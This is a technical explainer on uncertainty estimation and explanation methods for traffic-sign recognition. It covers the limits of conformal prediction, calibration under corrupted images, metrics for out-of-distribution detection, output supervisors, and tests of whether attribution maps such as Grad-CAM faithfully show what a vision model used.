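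No single speed limit is always the safest to assume. Driving at 80 past a school is dangerous, and so is slowing to 30 on a fast road with traffic close behind. A car that only displays the limit could show nothing and wait for the next frame. A set that contains both "stop" and "speed limit 30" is easier to act on, because the car can prepare to stop while it collects more frames.

Sets with one element can be wrong more than 1% of the time, because the 1% allowance is an average over all sets. Suppose 1,000 signs produce 500 one-element sets and 500 large sets, and ten sets omit the true type. If all ten have one element, 2% of the one-element sets are wrong, and the car acts on those sets without extra caution. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring coverage separately for sets of different sizes, which would reveal this problem.

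Strict error allowances can make the sets too large to use. In *Can Conformal Prediction Obtain Meaningful Safety Guarantees for ML Models?*, Seferis, Burton and Cheng (2023) found that conformal prediction with leading models on ImageNet did not deliver the guarantees that safety-critical applications would require. They link the sets to top-k accuracy, the share of images whose true class is among the model's k highest-ranked answers. For example, if the true sign type is among the top five answers for only 99% of images, sets of those five answers cannot reach 99.9% coverage.

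### Why coverage does not bound the failure rate

Using conformal prediction to prove that a model fails in at most 1% of cases is a mistake, as Coppola and Mazo (2025) show in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*. They find this mistake in three recent papers on the safety of control systems.

The method could be used to predict whether the recogniser's output is right or wrong. It would then return {right} for a favourable calibration set and {right, wrong} for an unfavourable one. The second set always contains the truth but gives no information about the output. Even if the recogniser's true error rate is above 1%, the method can still meet its guarantee by returning {right, wrong} often enough. Engineers who happen to get {right} therefore cannot conclude that the error rate is below 1%. For that they need a binomial bound, as in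 the leaves of an uncertainty wrapper.

The coverage guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have drawn. With a set of 999 images and α = 1%, the true coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters 990 and 10. It has a 46% chance of being below 99%, although it is unlikely to be far below. At 99% confidence, the engineers can claim a coverage of only about 98.1%. To claim 99% coverage at that confidence, they would have to use the 997th smallest score as the threshold, which makes the prediction sets larger. Coverage varies most between calibration sets when they are small, so Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) propose a guarantee for a single conformal predictor in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*.

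Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) found in *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* that the uncertainty wrapper gave the most reliable uncertainties for single answers, a task conformal prediction was not designed for. For prediction sets, a combination of the two methods adapted best to the difficulty of the input and came closest to equal coverage across situations.

### Coverage for each type of sign

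Coverage can be 99% over all signs but much lower for a rare type. If stop signs make up 2% of the images and all the misses fall on them, half of the sets for stop signs lack the right answer. Kasa and Taylor (2023) found that conformal methods frequently violated the intended coverage for many classes in large image datasets when some classes were much rarer than others.

Engineers can calibrate each class separately, as Angelopoulos and Bates describe. They calculate one threshold from stop signs, another from 30 limits, and so on for each class. A new image gets "stop" in its set if the score for "stop" passes the threshold for stop signs. The guarantee then holds for each type of sign, but calibrating this way requires far more data. For α = 1%, a class needs at least 99 calibration images. With fewer, no finite threshold meets the guarantee, and every set has to include the class.

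A separate guarantee for each type of traffic sign is hard to obtain from the GTSRB test set, which has only about ten physical signs per type. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, by Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, addresses the problem of giving such guarantees when there are many classes. A carmaker could pool similar types, such as all speed limits, but the guarantee would then hold only for the pool as a whole. Missing a stop sign can cause a fatal accident, so collecting several hundred examples of stop signs seems reasonable.

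Another option is to change the score. The standard method gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard cases too rarely and easy ones too often. Adaptive prediction sets add classes from the highest softmax value down until the sum reaches a calibrated threshold. This usually spreads coverage more evenly but does not guarantee equal coverage. No method can guarantee the stated coverage for every individual image without further assumptions.

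### Repeated frames and different roads

Both methods assume that the calibration cases are independent and come from the same distribution as those on the road, so repeated frames of one sign violate the independence assumption here too. If the 999 calibration images come from 33 signs with about 30 frames each, a single badly worn sign can produce all the highest scores and determine the threshold, and another 33 signs might give a very different threshold. Taking one random frame from each of 999 signs solves this problem but discards most of the footage.

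Errors on the road will still come in clusters. Neither coverage per frame nor a miss rate over pooled frames shows how those errors are spread over individual signs. Engineers who need a guarantee for each sign should calibrate on whole series of frames, with one score per sign.

The average error rate of conformal prediction can change with the mix of conditions. Suppose conformal sets miss the true sign type in 0.5% of dry images and 3% of rainy ones. If 20% of the calibration images are rainy, the overall miss rate is 1%. In a wet month with 60% rain, it doubles to 2%. A wrapper that separates rain from dry weather avoids this problem because its bounds apply within each leaf. Engineers can give conformal prediction the same advantage by using separate thresholds for rain and dry weather.

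Neither method protects against changes within a group. If the calibration data contain only drizzle, the bound for "rain" is too low in a cloudburst. A new camera or a redesigned sign can invalidate the bound in every leaf. Kasa and Taylor found that coverage fell sharply under distribution shift for many conformal methods and types of network. The 0.1% left over by a guarantee at 99.9% confidence does not account for such changes, so engineers need separate evidence that the calibration data match conditions on the road.

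### Guarantees for detectors

A classifier's set is of no help if the detector never finds the sign. Conformal risk control extends the method to such errors by calibrating a setting of the detector, for instance the confidence below which it discards boxes. Let the loss be the share of signs in an image that the detector misses. Engineers choose the highest confidence threshold λ at which the average loss R̂ on n calibration images satisfies

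$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 999 images and α = 1%, the losses may total at most 9. A lower threshold detects more signs but also produces more false alarms, which this guarantee does not limit.

*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) distinguishes guarantees for objects from guarantees for images. An object-level guarantee of 99% means the detector handles at least 99% of signs correctly on average. An image-level guarantee can require it to handle every sign correctly in 99% of images, which is stricter when an image contains several signs. If each image shows four signs and the detector has an independent 1% chance of missing each one, it misses at least one sign in 3.9% of images.

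Many published guarantees for detectors leave out missed objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that some methods calibrate only the class or the box of objects that the detector has found. Another method, for railway signals, enlarges the detected boxes until they cover the true objects. This cannot help when the detector finds nothing in an image, and for two of the three detectors tested, no enlargement could bring the losses down to the permitted level.

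The same paper found only one earlier conformal method aimed at driving in adverse conditions, AR-CP, which labels road users on an augmented-reality display. If the set of possible classes becomes too large, the display shows their common parent class. If the method were applied to traffic signs, the set {30, 50, 80} would become "speed limit", which could at least prompt the driver to look. But the reported coverage combines all driving conditions, so high coverage in clear weather could hide a shortfall in fog.

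## Uncertainty on degraded and unfamiliar images

A sign recogniser that is well calibrated in clear weather may still be overconfident in a snowstorm, when a warning matters most. Engineers test for this with degraded and unfamiliar images. A degraded image shows a sign the model was trained to recognise, obscured by rain, blur or noise, so one of the model's classes is still correct. An unfamiliar image, such as a new type of sign, fits none of the classes, so every answer is wrong and the car depends entirely on the uncertainty estimate.

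### Calibration as images get worse

In the standard test, engineers raise the severity of a corruption step by step, as they do when testing accuracy, and plot calibration error alongside accuracy. The uncertainty estimate is still right if confidence falls as far as accuracy does. If accuracy drops from 99% to 70% while average confidence drops only from 99% to 90%, the expected calibration error (ECE) is at least 0.20.

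Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison of this kind in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They applied 16 corruptions at five levels to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, which gave 80 altered versions of each. The table lists the median and upper-quartile ECE across these versions.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
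|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Calibration worsened for every method as the images became more degraded. Temperature scaling uses a single correction chosen on clean images, and on CIFAR-10 its upper-quartile calibration error was almost four times its median. Ensembles held up best, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals, so ensembles' advantage does not simply come from their size.

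Newer models behave differently on ImageNet. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT are underconfident on ordinary images. ConvNeXt has an accuracy of 86.2% but an ECE of 0.094. Corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy. In these models, this at first offset the underconfidence, so their ECE fell as the images got worse. Temperature scaling removes the initial underconfidence, leaving none to offset the effect of corruption. It cut ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary images to 0.016, but at the highest severity it left EVA's ECE 0.034 higher than without scaling.

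ECE falls in such a model partly because two errors happen to offset each other. But when Hekler and colleagues retrained the networks on a specialised task, classifying images of skin lesions, calibration error again rose along with classification error, even for ConvNeXt and BEiT. Sign recognition is also specialised, so a carmaker should expect overconfidence in bad weather until its own tests show otherwise.

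Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested calibration under real changes, such as new regions and different medical scanners, rather than simulated corruptions. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. Models that started from a foundation model, a large network already trained on broad data, were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and ensembling improved calibration in both groups. For single models, adding about one unrelated texture picture for every ten calibration images improved calibration under shift, but often worsened it on ordinary images. In ensembles, it often worsened calibration under shift too. The best combination was applying temperature scaling to each retrained foundation model and then averaging their predictions.

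Ensembles can still fail under severe conditions. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests models for satellite images, an ensemble lowered one model's expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.026 under moderate cloud but raised it by 0.027 under the heaviest cloud. Temperature scaling fitted on clear images barely changed another model's ECE under moderate cloud, from 0.400 to 0.403. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports that temperature scaling did not help small vision-language models on degraded images either, because it can redistribute probability but cannot create a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones.

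Tests with corruptions such as rain and blur can also overstate how much a model's confidence will fall when a familiar object has a new design. For example, a model trained on printed speed limit signs might be shown an illuminated one, which belongs to a known class but looks different. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compares such unseen subtypes with corruptions that reduce accuracy by the same amount. The corruptions lowered average confidence by 17.3 percentage points, but the unseen subtypes lowered it by only 9.9.

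### Scoring how familiar an image is

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is of a kind the training data did not represent, such as a sign introduced after training or an advertisement with a red ring and a large number. It can be harder to decide whether a foreign sign is OOD. Zhao and colleagues point out that designs differ between regions even for nominally identical signs. A German recogniser still has a correct class for a foreign stop sign, but not for a foreign sign without a German equivalent.

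An OOD detector gives each image a familiarity score and flags it if the score is below a threshold. The simplest score is the highest softmax value. Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, however, so it ignores whether all of them are low. The energy score keeps this information:

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

Low energy suggests a familiar image. The first row of the table uses the class scores from the earlier example with three types of sign, and the second row subtracts 3 from each score.

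| Image | Class scores | Highest softmax value | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sign | 4, 2, 1 | 84.4% | −4.17 |
| Unfamiliar object | 1, −1, −2 | 84.4% | −1.17 |

A third approach looks at the network's features, the numbers φ(x) from which its last layer calculates the class scores. Engineers record the average features μ_c of each class in the training data and measure how far a new image is from the nearest average. The Mahalanobis distance is a common choice:

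$$d(x) = \min_c \,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix Σ describes how features normally vary within a class. A deviation counts for more if familiar images rarely vary in that direction.

None of these scores is reliable for every image. The advertisement with the red ring may produce high class scores and features close to those of a real speed-limit sign. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) compared 21 detectors on eight classifiers. Variants of the Mahalanobis distance did best on six of the classifiers, but only slightly better than the next-best detector.

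Engineers can also use a vision-language model such as CLIP and add names of things that are not signs, such as "advertisement" or "shop logo", to the list of sign names. The detector then calculates the sign names' share of the image's total similarity to all the names. A low share suggests an unfamiliar image.

### What the error rates count

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. It is 50% for random guessing and 100% for perfect separation.

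The other common metric, FPR@95, has a misleading name. FPR stands for "false positive rate", and OOD benchmarks usually treat familiar images as the positives, so a false positive is an unfamiliar image that the detector accepts. Most people would call that a miss. If a paper treats unfamiliar images as the positives, FPR is the rate of false alarms. Lower is better in both cases.

| Metric | Fixed in advance | Reported |
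|---|---|---|
| FPR@95 in most OOD benchmarks | The detector accepts 95% of familiar images, so it flags 5% by mistake | Share of unfamiliar images that it accepts |
| False alarm rate at 95% detection | The detector flags 95% of unfamiliar images | Share of familiar images that it flags by mistake |

### A good detector with mostly false alarms

Neither AUROC nor these rates depend on how common unfamiliar signs are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. If a share π of all signs is unfamiliar, and the detector flags a share D of these and a share F of the familiar ones, the share of alarms that are correct is

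$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi) F}$$

A hypothetical detector of unfamiliar signs has an AUROC of 95%, and its scores for familiar and unfamiliar signs follow normal distributions of equal width. A fleet of cars using it passes 100,000 signs, of which 100 are unfamiliar. The table shows the results for three thresholds.

| Threshold | Unfamiliar signs flagged | Familiar signs flagged | Share of alarms that are false |
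|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 95% of unfamiliar signs | 95 | About 24,800 | 99.6% |
| Accepts 95% of familiar signs | 75 | 4,995 | 98.5% |
| Accepts 99.9% of familiar signs | 22 | 100 | 82% |

Under the strictest limit on false alarms, the detector misses 78 of the 100 unfamiliar signs, and most of its alarms are still false. Even a detector with an AUROC of 99% would flag 4,995 familiar signs while finding 95 unfamiliar ones. False alarms matter little if the car only waits for another frame, but handing control to the driver at every twentieth sign would be unacceptable.

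Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, prefer average precision to AUROC for such unbalanced data. Average precision is the share of correct alarms, averaged over all thresholds. But it depends on the mix of test images, so a test with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar signs would still make the detector look far too good.

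### Near and far unfamiliar images

Unfamiliar images are harder to detect when they resemble the training data. A foreign speed limit sign would be a near out-of-distribution (OOD) input for a German sign recogniser, while the house numbers in Fraunhofer IESE's scope check were far OOD inputs.

OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, reports results for near and far inputs separately. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) uses it to compare more than 20 earlier methods, taking familiar images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two versions of ImageNet. The next table draws on three other papers. *AOE* (2026) includes results for scoring images by their highest softmax value. *TINS* (2026) and *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) use vision-language models with added names or descriptions of unfamiliar things. Each percentage is the share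 of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones.

| Detector | Familiar images | Near images accepted | Far images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax value, in *AOE* | CIFAR-10 | 48.2% | 31.7% |
| Highest softmax value, in *AOE* | CIFAR-100 | 54.8% | 58.7% |
| *TINS* | CIFAR-100 | 33.4% | 2.9% |
| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* | ImageNet | 60.9% (one dataset, NINCO) | 18.2% (one dataset, Textures) |

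The newer detectors are much better at rejecting far images than near ones. The simple softmax detector is not on CIFAR-100, so "far" reflects the benchmark designers' view of the images, which may not match how hard they are for a given network to reject. Part of the advantage of *TINS* over softmax comes from its use of CLIP. *TINS* also learns about unfamiliar things during the test, which may be harder on a road where only one sign in 1,000 is unfamiliar.

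A 5% rate of false alarms is also high for a car. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which presents a dataset of 3.1 million images, includes results for a 1% rate. A detector called Gram accepted 35.7% of near images when set to accept 95% of familiar ones, and 54.6% when set to accept 99%. It rejected practically all "extreme" images at both settings.

### Who chooses the unfamiliar images

Critics object that these results depend on unfamiliar images chosen by hand. If those images come from a different collection than the familiar ones, a detector can score well by recognising the collection, for example by its cameras or typical backgrounds. Lee and Kang (2026) measured this effect in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*. They fitted detectors in the usual way, using one half of an unfamiliar dataset, and tested them on the other half. Then they repeated the test with detectors fitted only on other unfamiliar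 datasets. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Detector | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula, nothing fitted | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Fitted combination of 13 measures | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| Fitted combination of all features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

On CIFAR-100, the detector with the best result under the usual procedure did worst on a new dataset. A carmaker that fitted such a detector to a collection of advertisements could get less protection against new sign types than a fixed formula would give. The objection is weaker for the many detectors that have only one adjustable constant, which researchers choose on a separate validation dataset. Lee and Kang found no inflation of benchmark results in that case.

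Rozumnyi and colleagues respond to the objection by taking unfamiliar images from ImageNet itself. They examined 2,597 validation images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any class. Only 655 definitely showed something outside the 1,000 classes, while 962 contained a known class and the rest remained unclear. Of the 474 images that the earlier annotators had explicitly placed outside all classes, 197 contained a known one. In a benchmark with such labelling errors, a detector would be marked wrong for correctly treating these images as familiar.

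At the usual threshold, the best detector for an ordinary classifier still accepted 64.4% of the 655 verified images, and no combination of model and detector in the study accepted less than 51%. But these images had already misled the people who first labelled ImageNet, so they are probably much harder than a typical unfamiliar object. The selection of images in this benchmark is therefore also biased, but in the opposite direction.

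Traffic signs allow more controlled tests. Engineers can leave a few German sign types out of training and use them as the unfamiliar signs, which keeps the cameras and roads the same. They can also use foreign signs from TS-1M, which includes hundreds of types that a classifier trained on GTSRB has never seen, although the cameras then differ too. The older cross-region dataset CRTS is less suitable because, according to Zhao and colleagues, it merges ten datasets into 46 common categories and leaves out many signs specific to one region.

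To find out which unfamiliar objects cars encounter and how often, a carmaker would have to take a random sample of the boxes its detector reports on the road and have people label those that fit no class. If one box in 1,000 contains an unfamiliar object, finding about 100 of them takes 100,000 boxes, and the sample still cannot include signs designed after it was collected.

### Supervisors that reject doubtful outputs

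A supervisor is a component that monitors the model's uncertainty while the car is driving. When the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the supervisor rejects the model's output and starts a safe fallback. Weiss and Tonella tested supervisors on four image datasets, including a European traffic-sign dataset with many poor-quality images.

They set the threshold using only correct outputs on ordinary validation images. A permitted false alarm rate of 10%, for example, allows the supervisor to reject about 10% of those outputs. They deliberately did not tune it to catch known failures, because failures on the road may not resemble them. Lee and Kang's later results on fitted OOD detectors support this caution.

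The table shows their results for traffic signs with plain softmax confidence. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the rounded figures in the others.

| Test images | Permitted false alarms | Accuracy without supervisor | Outputs accepted | Accuracy of accepted outputs | Errors caught | Correct outputs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% | 81% | 89% | 90% | 53% | 1% |
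| Ordinary | 10% | 81% | 75% | 97% | 88% | 10% |
| Corrupted | 1% | 79% | 85% | 90% | 60% | 3% |
| Corrupted | 10% | 79% | 70% | 97% | 90% | 14% |

At the 10% setting, the supervisor let through wrong outputs on about 2% of both the ordinary and the corrupted images, but it rejected more correct outputs on the corrupted ones. This effect was much larger for handwritten digits, where the same setting rejected about 38% of the correct outputs after corruption. A car's fallback must therefore be safe even if the supervisor triggers it often in bad weather. The corrupted images, which Weiss and Tonella call out-of-distribution, still show known classes, so the results do not establish how well the supervisor would reject a foreign sign.

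To compare supervisors, Weiss and Tonella combine the accuracy A of the accepted outputs with the share Δ of outputs accepted:

$$S_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,A\,\Delta}{\beta^2 A + \Delta}$$

With β = 1, accuracy on accepted inputs and the share of inputs accepted count equally. By this measure ensembles did best overall, but plain softmax had the best average rank on traffic signs. Equal weights are hard to justify for safety, though. A system without a supervisor accepts everything at 81% accuracy and scores 0.90, while the supervisor that raises accuracy to 97% scores only 0.85. With β = 0.5, which gives accuracy more weight, the system scores 0.84 without the supervisor and 0.92 with it.

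The results also look less favourable for a more accurate recogniser, because errors become as rare as unfamiliar signs. Suppose a recogniser reads 99.5% of signs correctly, and its supervisor catches 88% of errors while rejecting 10% of correct readings. Among 1,000 signs, the supervisor would catch four or five of the five errors and reject about 100 correct readings. If it were set to reject only 1% of correct readings, it would catch 53% of errors, so it would reject about ten correct readings but miss roughly half of the five errors.

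## Testing whether highlighted image regions show what the model used

A sign recogniser can be accurate and well calibrated while relying on the trees behind the sign. To check for this, engineers often look at an attribution map, which scores each image region by its influence on the output and is usually shown as a heat map over the photograph. If the highlighted region is the sign, the model seems to be using the sign. This conclusion is sound only if the map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model used.

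### From "depends on the sign" to a test

The requirement "The decision shall depend on the sign" is too vague to test. Almost any classifier meets it in one sense, because changing the sign changes the answer. Engineers want the decision to depend on nothing else, and they can state this as a requirement on the model's behaviour or on its attribution maps.

The behavioural version is the test described earlier, in which engineers paste each sign onto new backgrounds. Researchers have used similar tests on everyday objects. *Time for a Background Check!* (Sehwag, Oak and colleagues, 2020) measured how accurate 32 networks remained after the background changed, and how well they could guess the class with the object hidden. *Noise or Signal* (2020) measures how much a network depends on the right background by the gap between its accuracy on images with backgrounds from the same class and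 on images with backgrounds from a random class.

A requirement on the maps could be that at least 80% of the attribution lies inside the sign's outline in 95% of test images (both numbers are invented). To test this, engineers need a method for making the maps, a rule for adding up the scores and evidence that the maps are faithful, none of which they need for the behavioural version.

### How Grad-CAM makes a map

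*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the most widely used methods for highlighting image regions. It works on convolutional networks, whose layers produce feature maps. Each feature map is a grid of numbers that records where in the image the network found a certain pattern. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer because its patterns are the most complex ones that still have a position in the image.

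1. Engineers run the image through the network and store the feature maps A¹, A² and so on.
2. They choose a class c, such as "speed limit 30", and calculate how its score yᶜ (before softmax) would change if each cell of each feature map changed slightly.
3. They average these gradients over the Z cells of a feature map, which gives the map a single weight.
4. They add up the weighted feature maps, set negative values to zero and enlarge the result to the size of the image.

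As formulas, steps 3 and 4 are

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose one feature map responds to red curves and has a weight of 0.5, and another responds to leaves and has a weight of −0.2. A cell on the sign's ring with the values 4 and 0 scores 2.0. A cell in the trees with the values 0 and 3 scores −0.6, which is set to zero, so the cell stays dark. If the network had learned to use leaves as evidence for this sign, the second weight might be 0.4, and the cell in the trees would light up with a score of 1.2.

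Grad-CAM gives each feature map one weight for the whole image, so it can highlight a cell that had no influence on the output if the same pattern mattered elsewhere. Its heatmap is also coarse. It has 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, and many newer networks reduce a standard 224 by 224 pixel image to 7 by 7 cells.

### Integrated gradients and occlusion

Integrated gradients scores individual pixels. A plain gradient has the weakness that it can be close to zero for an important pixel once the network is certain of its answer, because a slight change no longer makes a difference. The method therefore starts from a baseline image x̄, often a black one, fades in the real image x and adds up the gradients of the class score S along the way:

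$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - \bar x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(\bar x + t\,(x-\bar x)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

The scores of all pixels add up to the difference in S between the image and the baseline. The choice of baseline matters a great deal for traffic signs because a black baseline makes the factor xᵢ − x̄ᵢ zero for every black pixel. The black digits of a speed limit sign then get no attribution, even if the network uses only those digits.

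Occlusion needs only the network's outputs. Engineers cover one part of the image at a time and record how far the network's confidence falls. Moving a 64-by-64-pixel window across a 224-by-224-pixel image in steps of 8 pixels takes 441 passes through the network, while Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. RISE, a variant of occlusion, dims random combinations of regions and needs 4,000 to 8,000 passes. Kernel SHAP also hides random combinations and then calculates how much each region contributes on average.

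### The share of the map inside the sign

The simplest test of a map is to measure what share of the image's positive attribution falls inside the sign's outline. This requires an outline for every image. GTSRB comes only with bounding boxes, as *Smaller is Better* (2025) notes, and half of the box around a triangular sign is background. *Synset Signset Germany* provides an exact mask for each of its computer-generated images.

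A high share of the map's total value inside the sign is weak evidence on cropped images. If a round sign fills 80% of the width and height of a square crop, it covers about 50% of the area, so a map with the same value everywhere scores about 50%. A fixed blob in the centre would score nearly 100% on every image in GTSRB, because the crops centre the sign.

Coarse maps add to the problem because a single cell can cover both the sign and the background. In a 7 by 7 grid over this crop, 13 cells lie entirely on the sign, 12 entirely on the background and 24 on both. A warm cell at the sign's edge may mean that the network uses the red ring, the sky or the contrast between them. Even with a sharp map that correctly marks a digit, engineers cannot tell whether the network used the digit's shape or its colour. Explanations in concepts or words are meant to provide that information.

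Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) raise a more basic objection in *RISE*. If a network recognises cars by the road beneath them, a faithful map marks the road and gets a poor score. The share tests the model and the map together, so a low value does not show which is at fault.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests that do not depend on where people think the network should look. In the deletion test, engineers remove pixels from the highest score on the map to the lowest and plot the network's confidence against the share of pixels removed. A steep fall in confidence, which gives a small area under the curve, suggests that the map assigned high scores to the pixels the network used. In the insertion test, they start with a blurred image and restore the pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

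In an invented example, an image of a 30 speed-limit sign has four equal-sized parts. Map A ranks the digit 3 first, and map B ranks the trees first.

| Share removed | Removed under map A | Confidence | Removed under map B | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Nothing | 95% | Nothing | 95% |
| 25% | Digit 3 | 30% | Trees | 90% |
| 50% | Ring | 15% | Ring | 80% |
| 75% | Digit 0 | 5% | Digit 0 | 75% |
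| 100% | Trees | 5% | Digit 3 | 5% |

Joining the points with straight lines gives areas of 0.25 for map A and 0.74 for map B. The insertion test uses the same fill for hidden parts. Map A's order raises the confidence from 5% to 75%, 85%, 90% and then 95%, an area of 0.75. Map B's order also starts from 5%, then gives 5%, 15%, 30% and 95%, an area of 0.25. Map A does better on both tests.

*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets a deletion area of 0.27 to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the network stops recognizing the class. This is exact only if the confidence drops from 100% to zero in a single step. Map A has a similar area, but most of its drop in confidence occurs as the first quarter of the pixels is removed.

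Removing a pixel means replacing it, and the replacement can itself affect the model's answer. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a network may mistake an oval region pasted onto a plain canvas for a balloon. They use a constant colour for deletion, because networks can often infer small blurred areas from their surroundings, and blur for insertion. On ImageNet, with a ResNet50 network, their own method, RISE, had a deletion area of 0.108 (lower is better), against 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for the sliding window. Its insertion area was 0.727 (higher is better), against 0.677 and 0.662. The deletion result is weaker evidence for RISE, because RISE makes its map by darkening regions and the test scores the map in a similar way, by blacking out pixels.

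*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) examined how much the fill matters by comparing more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images, using fills such as black, the average colour, noise and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking of the methods depended strongly on the fill. The insertion ranking was much more stable, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images that were very unlike the training data. The test therefore mostly rewarded maps that quickly made a strange image look normal again.

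They also proved that the problem occurs in a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If a bright pixel has value 0.9 and weight 2, and a dark one has value 0.1 and weight 5, painting each one black changes the output by 1.8 and 0.5 respectively, so the bright pixel seems more important. Adding random noise that averages 0.5 instead changes the output by 1.0 and 2.5 on average, so the dark pixel seems more important. The best possible methods also depend on the test. They include integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE when pixels are painted black, but are the plain gradient and a smoothed version of it when noise is added.

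Integrated gradients with a black baseline leaves out the black digits of a speed limit sign. A deletion test that fills removed pixels with black cannot expose this omission, because the digits are already black. Picard and colleagues found that none of the usual fills removed information without making the image strange. They propose a generated image that produces almost no activity in the network's second-to-last layer. This fill balances the two goals better, but engineers have to generate a new one for each model.

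### Retraining without the marked pixels

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is another way to deal with the unfamiliar images created by removing pixels. Engineers calculate a map for every training and test image, replace the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 30%, with a constant colour, and train a new network on the altered training images, so that the fill is already part of its training data. If the new network's accuracy falls much further than it does when random pixels are removed instead, the map has found pixels that carry information about the class.

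But the test examines the new network, which may learn to use the ring even if the network in the car read the digits. A good map can also get a bad result. If it marks the digits exactly, the blanked area has the shape of a 30, and the new network can still read the number. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) leaves ROAR out of its comparison of faithfulness tests because ROAR changes the model. ROAR also takes far more computation than a deletion curve, since it requires training a network for every method and every share of removed pixels.

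### Randomising the weights

A saliency map that reflects what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first test, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

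The networks classified ImageNet photographs, handwritten digits or small pictures of clothing. The table summarises the results for the first test.

| Method | Effect of random weights on the map |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changes clearly |
| Grad-CAM | Changes clearly |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changes |
| Integrated gradients | Looks similar, but the signs of the scores become unrelated |

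Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that does not use the network. This matters for traffic signs, which consist almost entirely of strong edges. An edge filter would outline the ring and digits, and an engineer might take the picture as proof that the network uses them. In maps from integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers.

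A method that fails the 2018 tests should not be used to debug a network, but passing them proves little, because a method could react strongly to the weights and still mark the wrong pixels. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. It used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, even guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave a visibly different map for a random network. GTSRB crops are a poor choice for the same test because they contain a single prominent object, which any map that follows edges will mark. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both of the 2018 tests to detectors, whose images contain more than one candidate object.

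### Planted shortcuts

The tests so far lack a correct map to compare with. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark of attribution methods, points out that common metrics can therefore only roughly compare methods and cannot measure their quality in absolute terms. Engineers can create a known answer by planting a shortcut in the training data. For example, they could add a small yellow square to a corner of every training image of one sign type, then add the square to images of other signs after training. If the network now classifies those signs as the first type, it uses the square, and a faithful map has to highlight it.

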